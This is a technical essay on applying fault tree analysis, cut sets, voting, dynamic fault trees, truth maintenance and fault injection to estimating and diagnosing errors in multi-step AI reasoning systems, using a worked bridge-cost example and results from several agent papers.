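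With a single lookup, the root answer is wrong with probability

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.153.

A vote among three lookups goes wrong with probability 3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028. This reduces the probability of a wrong root answer to

1 − (0.972 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.085.

The three fatal errors alone would give

1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.059.

Five lookups would reduce the total from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent, but no number of lookups could reduce it below this 5.9 per cent. A perfect document would reduce it further, to 5.7 per cent, with only three lookups. These figures probably overstate how much the vote helps, because copies of one model are likely to misread the same passages.

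Adding up the probabilities of the six minimal cut sets gives 0.09, a little above the exact 0.085. The Esary-Proschan bound is closer, at 0.087. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from 1. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, attributes the remaining gap to basic events that belong to more than one cut set, as each lookup does here.

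All these calculations assume that the split is correct. It could be wrong if, for example, the person wanted to know what it would cost to build the bridge today, which depends on construction prices rather than prices in general. If the split had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the total chance of failure would rise from 8.5 to 13.1 per cent, and a wrong split would be the most likely minimal cut set.

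### Why two lookups differ from two pumps

The cooling system gets water if either of its two pumps works, and nobody needs to know which one is working because their outputs join in one pipe. If two lookups give different figures, something has to choose between them. The cost can therefore be wrong even when only one lookup misreads the document, so the chance of a wrong cost isn't just the 0.01 probability that both misread it.

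If the system chooses blindly, it is wrong whenever both lookups are wrong and half the time when only one is. Its error rate is

0.10² + ½ × (2 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.10,

exactly the same as for one lookup. More lookups do not help a blind choice, since picking one of a hundred answers at random is no better than asking once.

Now suppose a selector, which might be a person or another model, chooses whenever the lookups disagree. If it picks the wrong figure with probability *s* when one of the two is right, the error rate becomes

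0.01 + 0.18*s*.

With a perfect selector, the error rate would be 0.01, as expected from two pumps. A selector that is wrong more than half the time would make two lookups worse than one. If the selector's error rate *s* is 0.10, the overall error rate is 0.028, the same as for a vote among three lookups, because the third lookup acts as a selector when the other two disagree. In the fault tree, the selector's mistake is a third basic event, and any two of the three events form a minimal cut set.

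Two lookups can be useful without a selector if the system is allowed not to answer. If it answers only when they agree, it will give no answer at least 18 per cent of the time, but misreadings will make it give a wrong cost at most 1 per cent of the time. Some tasks have a good selector. If a program has to pass a thorough set of tests, one correct program among ten attempts is enough, and the attempts behave much like redundant pumps.

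### AND and OR nodes in a web agent

Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTUREDAGENT*, describe a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a product that meets several conditions. Its plan is a tree with three types of node:

- An AND node succeeds if all its children succeed. For example, the agent must search for a coffee filter and also limit the price.
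- An OR node lists alternative strategies and succeeds as soon as one of them does.
- An ACTION node is a single operation in the browser, such as a click.

Because these definitions describe success, AND and OR swap places in the fault tree. Translating an OR node also requires a selector, because the agent ranks the alternatives and tries the best one first, and a language model helps judge whether the objective has been met. If the first strategy fails and the agent notices, it can try the next, as with a second pump. If it mistakes the failure for a success, it stops. An OR node with two strategies therefore has two minimal cut sets: {first fails, second fails} and {first fails, agent does not notice}.

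StructuredAgent succeeded on 53 per cent of 630 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, compared with 46 per cent for AgentOccam, an earlier agent. Both used a Claude model. StructuredAgent did much better on shopping tasks (53 against 38 per cent) and Reddit tasks (73 against 60 per cent). The two did about equally well on maps and on GitLab, a site for software projects.

These gains are weak evidence for alternatives as a form of redundancy. The agent can also repair a failed part of its plan by adding or changing steps, so Lobo and colleagues switched repair and alternatives off separately. On 60 difficult shopping tasks, the agent with alternatives but no repair succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time according to one of the judges, compared with 16.7 per cent for the agent with neither. The difference is only two tasks, so alternatives alone had no clear effect. The agent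 also rarely used OR nodes in these tests, averaging at most 0.6 per task. Lobo and colleagues conclude that repair and alternatives bring complementary benefits, but this experiment supports that claim only for repair.

With another language model, Kimi K2, StructuredAgent did only about as well as AgentOccam overall, which fits the arithmetic of selectors better. Lobo and colleagues attribute this result to Kimi K2's weakness at splitting tasks and ranking alternatives.

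### Errors that cancel

Suppose the document understates the bridge's original cost by 20 per cent and the price index is 25 per cent too high. The answer is exactly right, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. If a reviewer corrects the index but not the cost, the answer becomes wrong.

A system is non-coherent if repairing a component can make the system fail or if a further failure can make it work again. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) gives the example of a fuel pump whose failure prevents an explosion by starving a faulty engine. Minimal cut sets cannot describe such systems because they list only failures, so the analyst needs prime implicants, which are minimal combinations of failed and working components sufficient to cause the top event. For the two errors in the bridge example, the prime implicants are {cost too low, index right} and {cost right, index too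 high}.

Prime implicants are harder to find than minimal cut sets. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the example of a crossroads. Cars A and B approach a red light, with B behind A, while car C has a green light. If A stops and B does not, B hits A. If A fails to stop and C drives on, A hits C. Expanding the gates of the fault tree gives these two combinations but misses a third prime implicant. If B fails to stop and C drives on, there will be a crash whatever A does. To find it, the analyst has to apply the consensus law,

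A X + (not A) Y = A X + (not A) Y + X Y.

Here X stands for "C drives on" and Y for "B fails to stop".

A common shortcut is to remove the working components from each prime implicant and then simplify. This is usually reasonable because most components work most of the time. At the crossroads it leaves {A fails to stop} and {B fails to stop}. For the bridge it leaves {cost too low} and {index too high}, the same sets that the translation rules give. The shortcut overstates the probability of a wrong answer for the bridge only slightly, because the document and the index are both wrong with probability 0.0006 and most of those pairs of errors would not cancel.

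The same shortcut justifies treating a harmful check as a fatal error. The prime implicant is strictly {subanswer right, check spoils it}, since a check cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong. Removing "subanswer right", which is not a failure, leaves {check spoils it}.

An analyst who keeps the full prime implicants cannot rely on the Esary-Proschan upper bound. Suppose errors in the document and the index always cancelled each other. Exactly one of the two would be wrong with probability 0.0488, but the bound gives 0.0482, which is too low. The bound fails because the two prime implicants can never occur together.

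Tsui, Ye and colleagues avoid the problem with a different definition in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They train AI models to find every minimal set of conditions that produces an outcome. In one of their examples, a server goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. Their theory assumes that adding a fault never prevents the outcome. Where a real test breaks this assumption, they count a set of faults as sufficient if any part of it is sufficient. Under this definition, the two cancelling errors count as a failure because either error alone would cause one.

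Checking every subset of a large set takes too long, so Tsui and colleagues remove one element at a time and see whether the outcome still occurs. This test can mislead in a non-coherent system. For example, one of three errors might make an answer wrong on its own, while any two of them cancel and all three together make it wrong again. The set of three would then pass the test for minimality, even though one of its errors is sufficient alone.

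Engineers disagree about whether non-coherent models are worth the effort. Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, say this dispute explains why the *Fault Tree Handbook* has no NOT gates. A tree without NOT gates is probably good enough for estimating how often a reasoning system is wrong. It is less suitable for deciding what to correct, because it can't show that correcting one subanswer could make a correct root answer wrong.

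### Errors of degree

Each basic event in a standard fault tree, as *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines it, has the value 0 or 1. To apply such a tree to numerical estimates, the analyst has to decide how far from the truth a subanswer must be to count as wrong.

Suppose the person who asked about the bridge will accept an answer within 10 per cent of the true figure, and that the original cost and the price index must each be within 5 per cent. If both are 5 per cent too high, their product is 10.25 per cent too high, so the top event occurs without any basic event. A limit of 4.8 per cent for each number would prevent this, since 1.048² is just under 1.10. If the calculation multiplied ten numbers, the limit would have to be about 0.95 per cent for each.

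Strict limits make the tree too pessimistic because it counts many harmless errors as fatal. One remedy is to use two basic events for each number, such as "slightly wrong" and "badly wrong". A badly wrong cost is then fatal, while a slightly wrong one is masked. This requires more probabilities and still ignores the direction of the errors. For a calculation with many uncertain numbers, it is probably easier to draw each number at random from its plausible range and see how often the result is unacceptable.

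Voting also needs a limit. If two lookups give 2.1 million and 2.13 million, the system needs a rule that says whether they agree.

### Recording what depends on what

To apply the translation rules, the analyst must know which earlier results each step used. An ordinary graph of a chain of reasoning has an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. But when two arrows lead to the same step, the graph does not show whether that step needs both earlier results or only one. The fault tree needs an OR gate in the first case and an AND gate in the second.

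A hypergraph can show whether a step needs both of two earlier steps or can be reached from either one, because a single link, called a hyperedge, can join a set of earlier steps to a later one. One hyperedge from A and B to C means that C needs both, while separate hyperedges from A and from B can represent two independent ways to reach C.

Zhu and colleagues use hyperedges to find the decisive error in a failed run, which they define as the earliest step whose correction can make the result right. They first have the same model attempt the question again until they have one successful run and one failed run. A language model divides both into small steps, merges the steps that the runs share, and records which steps depend jointly on which others. A program then works backwards from the correct answer until it reaches a step that also occurs in the failed run. The steps that follow it only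 in the failed run are candidates for the decisive error. The program replaces each candidate with a corrected version and has the model redo everything after it. If the result is now right, that candidate is the decisive error. If no correction works, the program goes further back and repeats the search.

The table shows the percentage of failed runs that each method rescued within five such rounds. MATH500, like GSM8K, contains mathematics problems, while MBPP and KodCode contain programming tasks. AgentDebug and AgenTracer are earlier methods that look for the error only in the failed run.

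| Benchmark | Average steps | AgentDebug | AgenTracer | Paired runs | Paired runs and hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.2 | 37.6 | 46.2 | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| MATH500 | 12.4 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 54.9 | 64.6 |
| MBPP | 14.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 23.0 |
| KodCode | 18.2 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 34.8 | 53.4 |

Much of the improvement over the earlier methods comes from having a successful run for comparison. The hypergraph made the results slightly worse on the shortest runs and helped most on the longest, probably because a short run has few possible causes to rule out. A rescued run does not prove that the program found the true error, because the model can solve any question in the test some of the time and may succeed on the second try by luck. But luck affects all the methods, so it is unlikely to explain the hypergraph's whole advantage on long runs.

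The hypergraphs were fairly reliable. Two people independently reviewed 50 of them, and both considered 44 reasonable. When Zhu and colleagues had other language models repeat the work, the models differed most in which steps of the two runs they merged.

Extracting a structure from ordinary text seems to be harder. In *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 45 language models passages from scientific papers and asked questions about the systems described, including which parts formed a minimum cut set and which was a bottleneck. On average, the models answered 52.1 per cent of all the questions correctly. When they had to extract the structure itself, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 58.1 per cent on identifying its parts. Newer models may do better, and one text can have several reasonable structures. Still, an analyst should check any fault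 tree a model draws from a written argument before using it in calculations.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) examines where such graphs go wrong, using 2,417 questions that take two to four steps to answer and come with a reference decomposition. In the easiest test, nine models received the correct subquestions and subanswers and only had to draw the arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew exactly the right arrows for 98.6 per cent of the questions, and Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, did so for 77.8 per cent. Llama's most common mistake was a shortcut, usually an arrow straight to the final answer instead of to an intermediate step. In the bridge example, an arrow from one lookup straight to the multiplication would bypass the vote and make a masked error look fatal.

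Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of wrong arrows on 446 questions for which Llama had drawn a usable but incorrect graph. They scored the final answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. In one method, a program asked each subquestion several times, supplied only the subanswers that the arrows indicated, and combined the results according to how often each answer appeared. The score fell from 0.657 with the correct arrows to 0.599 with Llama's. In the other method, the model received the graph only as part of its prompt, and the score hardly changed, from 0.622 to 0.620.

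The second method looks more robust, but the model may have made little use of the arrows. If so, a fault tree based on that graph would not describe how the model reached its answer. A graph that the program enforces is a better basis for a fault tree, even though errors in the graph do more damage.

Enforcing the graph also gives a confidence level for each subanswer. When the final answer was wrong, Liu and colleagues looked for the first wrong subanswer whose inputs were all correct. In 70 per cent of cases, that subanswer had the lowest confidence of the intermediate subanswers. This helps a reviewer, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because questions with two to four steps have few intermediate subanswers to choose from.

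The models did worst when they also had to choose the subquestions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 92 per cent of the reference dependencies on two-step questions and 81 per cent on four-step questions, while Llama fell from 78 to 34 per cent. Llama's most common mistake was using too few steps, which it did on about a third of all the questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these decompositions may have been valid alternatives to the reference. But if a model leaves out a necessary subquestion, a fault tree drawn from its decomposition will have no basic event for the missing subanswer, and only the event "the split is wrong" will cover the omission.

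## When the tree is built while the reasoning runs

The methods so far assume that an analyst can list every basic event before the system runs. Without that list, there is no single structure function from which to find the minimal cut sets.

A reasoning system may have no single structure function, because its later subquestions can depend on its early answers. An error in an early answer then changes the later steps, and the new steps may lack the redundancy that would have masked the error. Hardware failures can also change a system's structure, but engineers can list the resulting structures in advance.

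### A question that decides the next step

Suppose the AI system that looks up the original cost of the old bridge first classifies the funding as public or private. The right answer is "public", but the system answers "private" 5 per cent of the time. If it answers "public", it looks up the cost three times in the public accounts and keeps the majority figure. If it answers "private", it looks up the cost once in the accounts of a company that used to run the bridge, and gets it wrong 80 per cent of the time. The example ignores other errors, such as mistakes in the public accounts.

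| Answer about funding | Probability | Next step | Chance of a wrong cost | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (right) | 0.95 | Three lookups and a vote | 0.028 | 0.0266 |
| Private (wrong) | 0.05 | One lookup in the wrong accounts | 0.80 | 0.0400 |
| Either | 1 | | | 0.0666 |

The cost is wrong in 6.7 per cent of runs, but an analyst who drew a fault tree only from the vote in a successful run would calculate 2.8 per cent. If the system had made the three lookups in the public accounts regardless of its answer about the funding, a wrong funding answer would not have mattered.

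The analyst would also choose the wrong improvement. Sixty per cent of the wrong costs follow a wrong funding answer. Using five lookups instead of three would reduce the vote's error rate from 2.8 to 0.9 per cent, but the overall error rate would fall only from 6.7 to 4.8 per cent. Asking the funding question three times and taking the majority answer would also add two questions, but it would reduce the overall rate to 3.4 per cent if the errors were independent.

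An ordinary fault tree can represent this example if the analyst knows about both branches. Let F mean that the funding answer is wrong, W that the lookup in the company's accounts gives a wrong cost, and L1, L2 and L3 that the lookups in the public accounts do. Then

*T* = F W + (not F)(L1 L2 + L1 L3 + L2 L3).

Removing "not F", the usual shortcut for non-coherent systems, leaves the minimal cut sets {F, W}, {L1, L2}, {L1, L3} and {L2, L3}. Their probabilities add up to 0.07, close to the true 0.067. But a system that asks ten such questions, each with two possible answers, could follow 1,024 different plans. If it also writes its own subquestions, some of its plans may contain steps nobody has thought of.

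### How ReAcTree expands its tree

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, describe an agent that builds its tree in this way while it does household tasks in a simulated home. It starts with one node for the whole task. At each step, the language model at a node can think, act or expand the tree. To expand it, the model writes a list of subgoals in plain language and chooses one of three rules for carrying them out:

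- A sequence carries out the subgoals in order and fails as soon as one fails.
- A fallback tries the subgoals in order and succeeds as soon as one succeeds.
- A parallel node attempts every subgoal and reports success if most of them succeed.

In a fault tree, a sequence becomes an OR gate and a fallback becomes an AND gate, with the usual extra event for a failure the agent does not notice. A parallel node can report success when the task has failed, for example when the task is to put three objects on a table and only two get there. The fault tree should therefore follow the task's requirements rather than the node's report.

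In one run, the task was to put a wine and a juice on the coffee table. The agent split this into two parallel subgoals, and split the one for the wine into finding it and putting it down. It checked its memory for the wine's location and found nothing, so it created a fallback with three subgoals, which were to search the kitchen, the living room and the bedroom. It looked on the kitchen table and in two fridges and eight cabinets, then reported failure. It searched the living room, failed again and went on to the bedroom, where the wine was.

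The agent had a fallback only because it had no record of the wine. If its memory had contained a wrong location, it might have gone straight there without planning an alternative, much as the wrong funding answer leads to a single lookup. The list could also have been wrong, because the home had a fourth room, a bathroom with a cabinet. If the wine had been there, all three searches would have failed.

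Fallbacks contributed much of the agent's success. With Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, the agent completed 46 of 100 tasks using sequences alone and 61 with fallbacks added. With LLaMA 3.1 70B, adding fallbacks raised the number from 36 to 58. In StructuredAgent, by contrast, alternative strategies had no clear effect on their own. One likely reason is that a household agent can easily tell whether it is holding the wine, so it has a good selector.

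After a failure, the agent can add new branches only where a fallback has another subgoal to try. For instance, the detailed steps for the living room did not exist until the kitchen search had failed. But according to the agent's pseudocode, a node that expands the tree returns the result of its subgoals as its own, without revising the list of subgoals. A wrong list is therefore fatal unless a fallback higher in the tree offers another route. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot revise wrongly expanded subgoals.

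They attributed four of the 39 tasks that the agent failed with Qwen 2.5 72B to missing or incorrect subgoals. They classed another six as incomplete searches, some of which may also have come from lists that left out a place. Most of the failures on these tasks had causes other than errors in the tree's structure, such as vague instructions or confusion between objects.

### Dynamic fault trees

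Dynamic fault trees extend fault trees to systems whose behaviour depends on what has happened so far. They add gates for order, spares and dependencies between components. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, a system has a primary unit P, a backup B and a switch S that activates the backup. If the switch fails and then the primary fails, the system goes down. If the primary fails first, the switch activates the backup, and a later switch failure is harmless. The set {S, P} therefore causes the top event only when S fails before P.

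Analysts record this with cut sequences, which are lists of failures in order. Here they are S then P, P then B, and B then P. Ignoring the order gives the ordinary cut sets {S, P} and {P, B}. The cut sets are still useful because preventing at least one failure in each keeps the system working.

A spare gate represents a component with one or more replacements, and activates the next replacement when the current one fails. Each spare has a dormancy factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies its failure rate while it is idle. A spare tyre, for example, wears more slowly than one on the road. The rooms in the wine search fit this gate well. The bedroom search is a spare with a dormancy factor of 0, because a search cannot go wrong before it starts.

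Including the order of failures makes the calculation harder. Katoen and Stoelinga write in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods* that minimal cut sets are no longer enough to analyse such a tree. Programs usually convert it to a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states. Each state records what has failed and, where necessary, in what order. A tree with hundreds of nodes can produce millions or even billions of states.

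Katoen and Stoelinga think engineers are too pessimistic about this, because programs can build the chain in pieces and simplify each piece before adding the next. On one model of a fault-tolerant computer, this cut the running time from more than three and a half hours to 65 seconds. Importance measures are a harder problem, and according to Ruijters and Stoelinga, nobody has developed them well for cut sequences.

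For the bridge, an analyst could use a functional dependency gate, in which one event triggers the failure of several components. If a wrong funding answer counts as the failure of all three lookups, the tree gives an error rate of 7.7 per cent. This is a little too high, because the company's accounts sometimes give the right cost, but it is much closer to the true rate than 2.8 per cent. An analyst who can't list the later branches can therefore treat any wrong answer that selects them as fatal, and will usually overestimate the error rate.

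But a dynamic fault tree still starts from a fixed list of basic events, and its gates can't add to that list. It can represent a spare that waits until the agent needs it, but not one that the agent invents, such as the bathroom if nobody listed it.

### A tree from one trace

A run's steps are fixed once it ends, so an analyst can draw an ordinary fault tree from the trace. The tree's cut sets are exact if the trace records what each step used. The analyst can use them to determine, for example, whether the vote would have survived if lookup 1 had gone wrong.

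The analyst cannot extend these verdicts to other runs, because one misreading is masked in a run with three lookups but fatal in a run that goes to the company's accounts. The trace of a three-lookup run also contains none of the steps that would have followed a wrong funding answer. To find out what those steps would have been, someone has to substitute a wrong answer and run the system again from that point.

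Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, similarly distinguishes fault-tree analysis from classical theories of causality. Fault-tree analysis looks for the causes of a failure in every possible scenario, using faults identified beforehand, while classical theories look for causes in one given scenario. A tree drawn from a trace uses fault-tree notation, but it looks for causes only in the scenario that was traced.

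The choice of traces to study can also mislead. About 99 per cent of the successful runs in the bridge example go through the vote, so an analyst who studied only successes would hardly see the other branch. Among failed runs, 60 per cent go through the company's accounts. A sample of failures would reveal the weakness quickly but make the single lookup seem like the system's normal behaviour.

### A tree of step types

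A reasoning system may generate its own questions, but it usually has only a few kinds of step, such as splitting a question, looking something up, combining answers and checking a result. An analyst can draw a small fault tree for each kind and reuse it wherever that step occurs.

*An Incremental Approach to Identifying Causes of System Failures* (Phan, 2016) builds fault trees from reusable templates of this sort. One template expands the event "input to this step is incorrect" into the earlier errors that could have caused it. Another expands "execution incorrectly reaches this step", meaning the system should not have been doing the step at all. For the bridge, the system wrongly reaches the company's accounts if the test "funding is private" wrongly holds, which happens if the funding answer is wrong. This second template prompts the analyst to ask how each branch began, which is easy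 to forget when looking only at the answers inside it.

Phan applied the method to models of four processes: issuing ballots, counting votes, chemotherapy and blood transfusion. Automatic methods often produce too many cut sets to be useful, so Phan's method starts by building a rough tree. The user picks one cut set from that tree, and a program expands only that one in detail. The program also removes some of the combinations that could not happen. A supervisor of an AI system could work in the same order, starting with the step types and drawing a detailed tree only for the most worrying combination.

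Phan's templates still need a model of the whole process, with every possible branch. A tree of step types avoids this by treating all steps of one type alike, but that can hide the most important differences. In the bridge example, 11.2 per cent of all lookups give a wrong cost, counting both sets of accounts. A vote among three lookups with that error rate would fail 3.5 per cent of the time, about half the true rate of 6.7 per cent. The estimate is too low because the bad lookups happen precisely when there is no vote. Separate types for "lookup in a vote" and "single lookup" would fix this case, but the analyst would have to know that the distinction matters.

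### Averages over many runs

Another option is to run the system many times and measure each step's average effect on the result. The supervisor makes one answer correct in some runs and wrong in others, leaves the rest of the system alone, and compares how often the cost is wrong in the two sets of runs. The difference is an expected version of Birnbaum importance. If a step does not occur in a run, it counts as having no effect there.

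| Step | Expected importance |
|---|---|
| Funding question | 0.772 |
| Each lookup in the public accounts | 0.171 |
| Lookup in the company's accounts | 0.050 |

The funding question scores far higher than the others, a warning that the vote alone did not provide. This method needs no list of branches because the system produces them as it runs. But an average can understate the importance of a rare step. The lookup in the company's accounts, in the last row, scores only 0.050 because the system rarely makes it, although it decides the result every time.

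The averages also do not identify cut sets. A wrong funding answer makes the cost wrong 80 per cent of the time, so {F} is neither a cut set nor harmless. If we counted any set of errors that causes failure at least three-quarters of the time, {F} would qualify, but it would not if the threshold were nine-tenths. Programs that search for minimal cut sets by experiment can't easily avoid this problem. Tsui and colleagues point out that the classic algorithms need a test that always gives the same result for the same set, and must start a new search for every context. Their method learns across contexts, but it still chooses from a finite list of elements.

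Averaging would also take about 2,400 runs to estimate the overall error rate of 6.7 per cent to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. That many runs may be reasonable for a system that answers similar questions every day, but not for a single expensive investigation.

### Truth maintenance

Long before language models, researchers had to handle reasoning that changes as it runs. A truth maintenance system is a program that records the reasons for each belief held by another program, the problem solver. Early versions kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time. When a contradiction appeared, they had to withdraw a belief and work out which others depended on it.

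de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, proposed labelling each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. He gives a small example with two assumptions, A and C. A implies *b*, C implies *d*, and A and C together imply *e*. The labels are therefore {A} for *b*, {C} for *d* and {A, C} for *e*.

Suppose the problem solver then finds that *b* and *d* contradict each other. The system records {A, C} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and deletes it from every label. Only *e* loses its support. The system keeps *b* and *d* but can no longer use them together, and it does not have to choose immediately which assumption to give up.

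We can use the same labels to track the bridge example while the system is still working. A now means that public money paid for the bridge, and R1 and R2 mean that the system read the accounts correctly on lookups 1 and 2. Each lookup returns 2 million.

| After | Label of "the bridge cost 2 million" | Smallest sets of false assumptions that remove all support |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup 1 | {A, R1} | {A}, {R1} |
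| Lookup 2 | {A, R1}, {A, R2} | {A}, {R1, R2} |

The sets in the label are like minimal path sets, and those in the last column are like minimal cut sets. Before the second lookup, a misreading on the first would have left the figure without support. Now the second lookup masks that error, but the funding assumption is still a single point of failure. The label changes when new evidence arrives, so nobody has to draw the tree in advance.

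If the system had decided that the funding was private, its only figure would depend on that assumption and one reading. A supervisor could see from the label that the answer had no redundancy, even without knowing that it was wrong. An answer that loses its support can still be right, though, since the company's accounts give the right cost 20 per cent of the time.

The labels also save work when the problem solver changes its assumptions. De Kleer gives an example with three choices, each between two values, and a slow calculation for every value. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which returns to the most recent choice after a contradiction, takes 14. The program can avoid eight of those by storing its earlier results and the reasons for each contradiction.

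On larger problems, though, the sets in a label can multiply as cut sets do, if a conclusion needs many facts and each fact has several independent sources of support. DeCoste (1991) calls this a "label explosion" and proposes compressing a whole label into a single assumption, which means the program has to do some extra work when it later needs the details.

The more serious difficulty with language models is getting an accurate record. De Kleer's method relies on the problem solver to report what each conclusion depends on. A language model may leave out an assumption it used, which makes the conclusion look safer than it is. A record is more trustworthy when a program enforces it, as with the graphs that Liu and colleagues tested.

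### Conflicts and hitting sets

Truth maintenance finds sets of assumptions that cannot all be true. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) shows how to derive the possible faults from such sets. The theory starts with a description of a system and an observation that is inconsistent with how the system should behave, then identifies the components whose failure would explain the inconsistency.

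*How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines a conflict as a set of components, at least one of which must be faulty given what is known about the system. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict, and the minimal hitting sets are the minimal diagnoses.

Suppose lookups 1 and 2 say that the bridge cost 2 million, but lookup 3 reads the same entry as 3 million. Readings 1 and 3 cannot both be right, and neither can readings 2 and 3, so the conflicts are {R1, R3} and {R2, R3}. Reiter's algorithm builds a tree of possible explanations:

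1. It starts with one conflict, {R1, R3}, and makes a branch for each member.
2. On the R3 branch, R3 belongs to both conflicts, so {R3} is a diagnosis.
3. On the R1 branch, the conflict {R2, R3} remains, so the algorithm branches again on R2 and R3.
4. Adding R2 gives the diagnosis {R1, R2}. Adding R3 gives {R1, R3}, which the algorithm discards because {R3} is enough.

Either lookup 3 went wrong or both of the others did. If each lookup independently misreads the accounts 10 per cent of the time, the first explanation is at least nine times as likely as the second. Taking a majority vote means choosing the first explanation.

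Now suppose the system finds a newspaper report that a private company paid for the bridge. This adds a conflict between the assumption of public funding, A, and the reliability of the newspaper, N. Neither earlier diagnosis explains this conflict, so each needs one more member. The new diagnoses are {R3, A}, {R3, N}, {R1, R2, A} and {R1, R2, N}. With the new evidence, the list of possible faults has grown to include some that did not exist when the reasoning began.

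Reiter's algorithm does not update its tree in this way by itself. Rodler, who studies diagnosis at the University of Klagenfurt, notes that it assumes the problem stays the same while it runs, and asks how to adapt it when new measurements keep arriving. Reiter had already raised the issue of new measurements in his original paper. Restarting after each measurement would give correct diagnoses but repeat much of the work.

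Diagnosis also depends on having evidence that can conflict. When the system wrongly classifies the funding as private, it makes one lookup and receives one figure. Nothing contradicts that figure, so the system makes no diagnosis. These runs produce most of the wrong costs. To catch them, the system would have to gather some evidence that seems unnecessary, such as a lookup in the public accounts even after it has ruled out public money.

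### Lineage-driven fault injection

Another way to find a missing branch is to cause an error deliberately and see what the system does. Alvaro and Tymon's *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* describes how companies already test large online services by breaking components on purpose, often on live traffic. Choosing what to break is difficult. Alvaro argues in the summary of a talk that random tests waste resources on uninteresting faults, while tests chosen by programmers are only as good as the programmers' intuition.

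*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) starts from a run that succeeded. The method traces the result back through the steps that produced it, called its lineage, and looks for the smallest sets of faults that would have broken every recorded route to the result. It then repeats the run, injecting one of those sets. If the system fails, the method has found a weakness. If the system recovers, the new run contains a route missing from the first, and the method adds faults that would break this route too.

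Here is how it would work on the bridge, supposing for the moment that each step always behaves the same way and that the company's accounts happen to contain the right cost:

1. The first run answers "public", makes three lookups and gets the right cost.
2. Working backwards gives four sets to test: {F}, {L1, L2}, {L1, L3} and {L2, L3}.
3. The tester forces the funding answer to be "private". The system turns to the company's accounts and still gets the right cost.
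4. This run contains a lookup that nobody had listed. The tester now forces both the funding answer and the new lookup to be wrong, and the system fails. The tester records {F, W}.
5. The tester tries the three pairs of lookups, and the system fails each time.

After five experiments, the tester has found all four minimal cut sets. One of them contains W, a component that did not appear in the original trace, so a tree drawn from that trace alone could not have included it.

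The method has worked on a large system. Alvaro and Andrus report results from a Netflix application with about 100 services. Any combination of these might fail, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities. They found 11 critical bugs in 200 experiments. These results don't measure how many bugs remained or how many a random search would have found, but they show that lineage can make the search practical when testing every combination is impossible.

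Applying it to a reasoning system would be harder, partly because the same fault may not always have the same effect. With the original numbers, a wrong funding answer still leads to the right cost in one run out of five, so a single run could make the error look harmless. If an error caused failure only 5 per cent of the time, the tester would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

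The tester also has to decide which wrong answer to insert. A crashed server gives no reply, but a wrong answer about funding might be "private", "half public" or "a gift from abroad", and each could lead to different questions. A tester who inserts only "private" would miss the branches that follow from the other answers.

If a complete search finds no problem, the guarantee should apply only to one particular input and one limit on the length of the run, according to the blog post *Improving automated fault injection*. For an online service, one input can represent millions of similar requests. But a reasoning system asked about a different bridge might use different sources and build a different tree, so the tester would have to decide how similar two questions must be before the result for one is evidence about the other.

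## Finding the decisive error in recorded runs

Fault injection starts from a successful run, but researchers who debug AI agents usually start from the trace of a failed run and look for the decisive error.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined this task formally and published a benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains traces of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In the other 126 "algorithm-generated" runs, a program assembled the team. For each run, human experts recorded which agent made the decisive error and at which step.

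### The definition

Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correcting step *i* saves the run if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ with step *i* corrected) = 0,

and the decisive error is the earliest step for which this is true.

The definition depends on what happens to the steps after *i*. Zhang and colleagues adjust them to ensure correctness, which could mean either that the later steps receive the corrected input but can still make mistakes, or that every later step becomes right. Under the second reading, correcting the first error always saves the run, even if that error was a bridge length that nobody used. The first reading is the useful one because it picks out errors that affected the outcome. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adopts something close to it by letting the rest of the run unfold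 from the correction.

### Saving a run and sinking a system

A single-point failure would sink the system by itself, whereas repairing a decisive error would have saved a particular run. The structure function φ expresses both. If *X* is the set of errors that occurred in a run, then

- error *i* is a single-point failure if φ({*i*}) = 1;
- correcting *i* saves the run if φ(*X*) = 1 and φ(*X* without *i*) = 0.

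The second condition depends on what else went wrong. In a fixed tree of AND and OR gates, correcting an error prevents the run from failing only if the error belongs to every minimal cut set that occurred.

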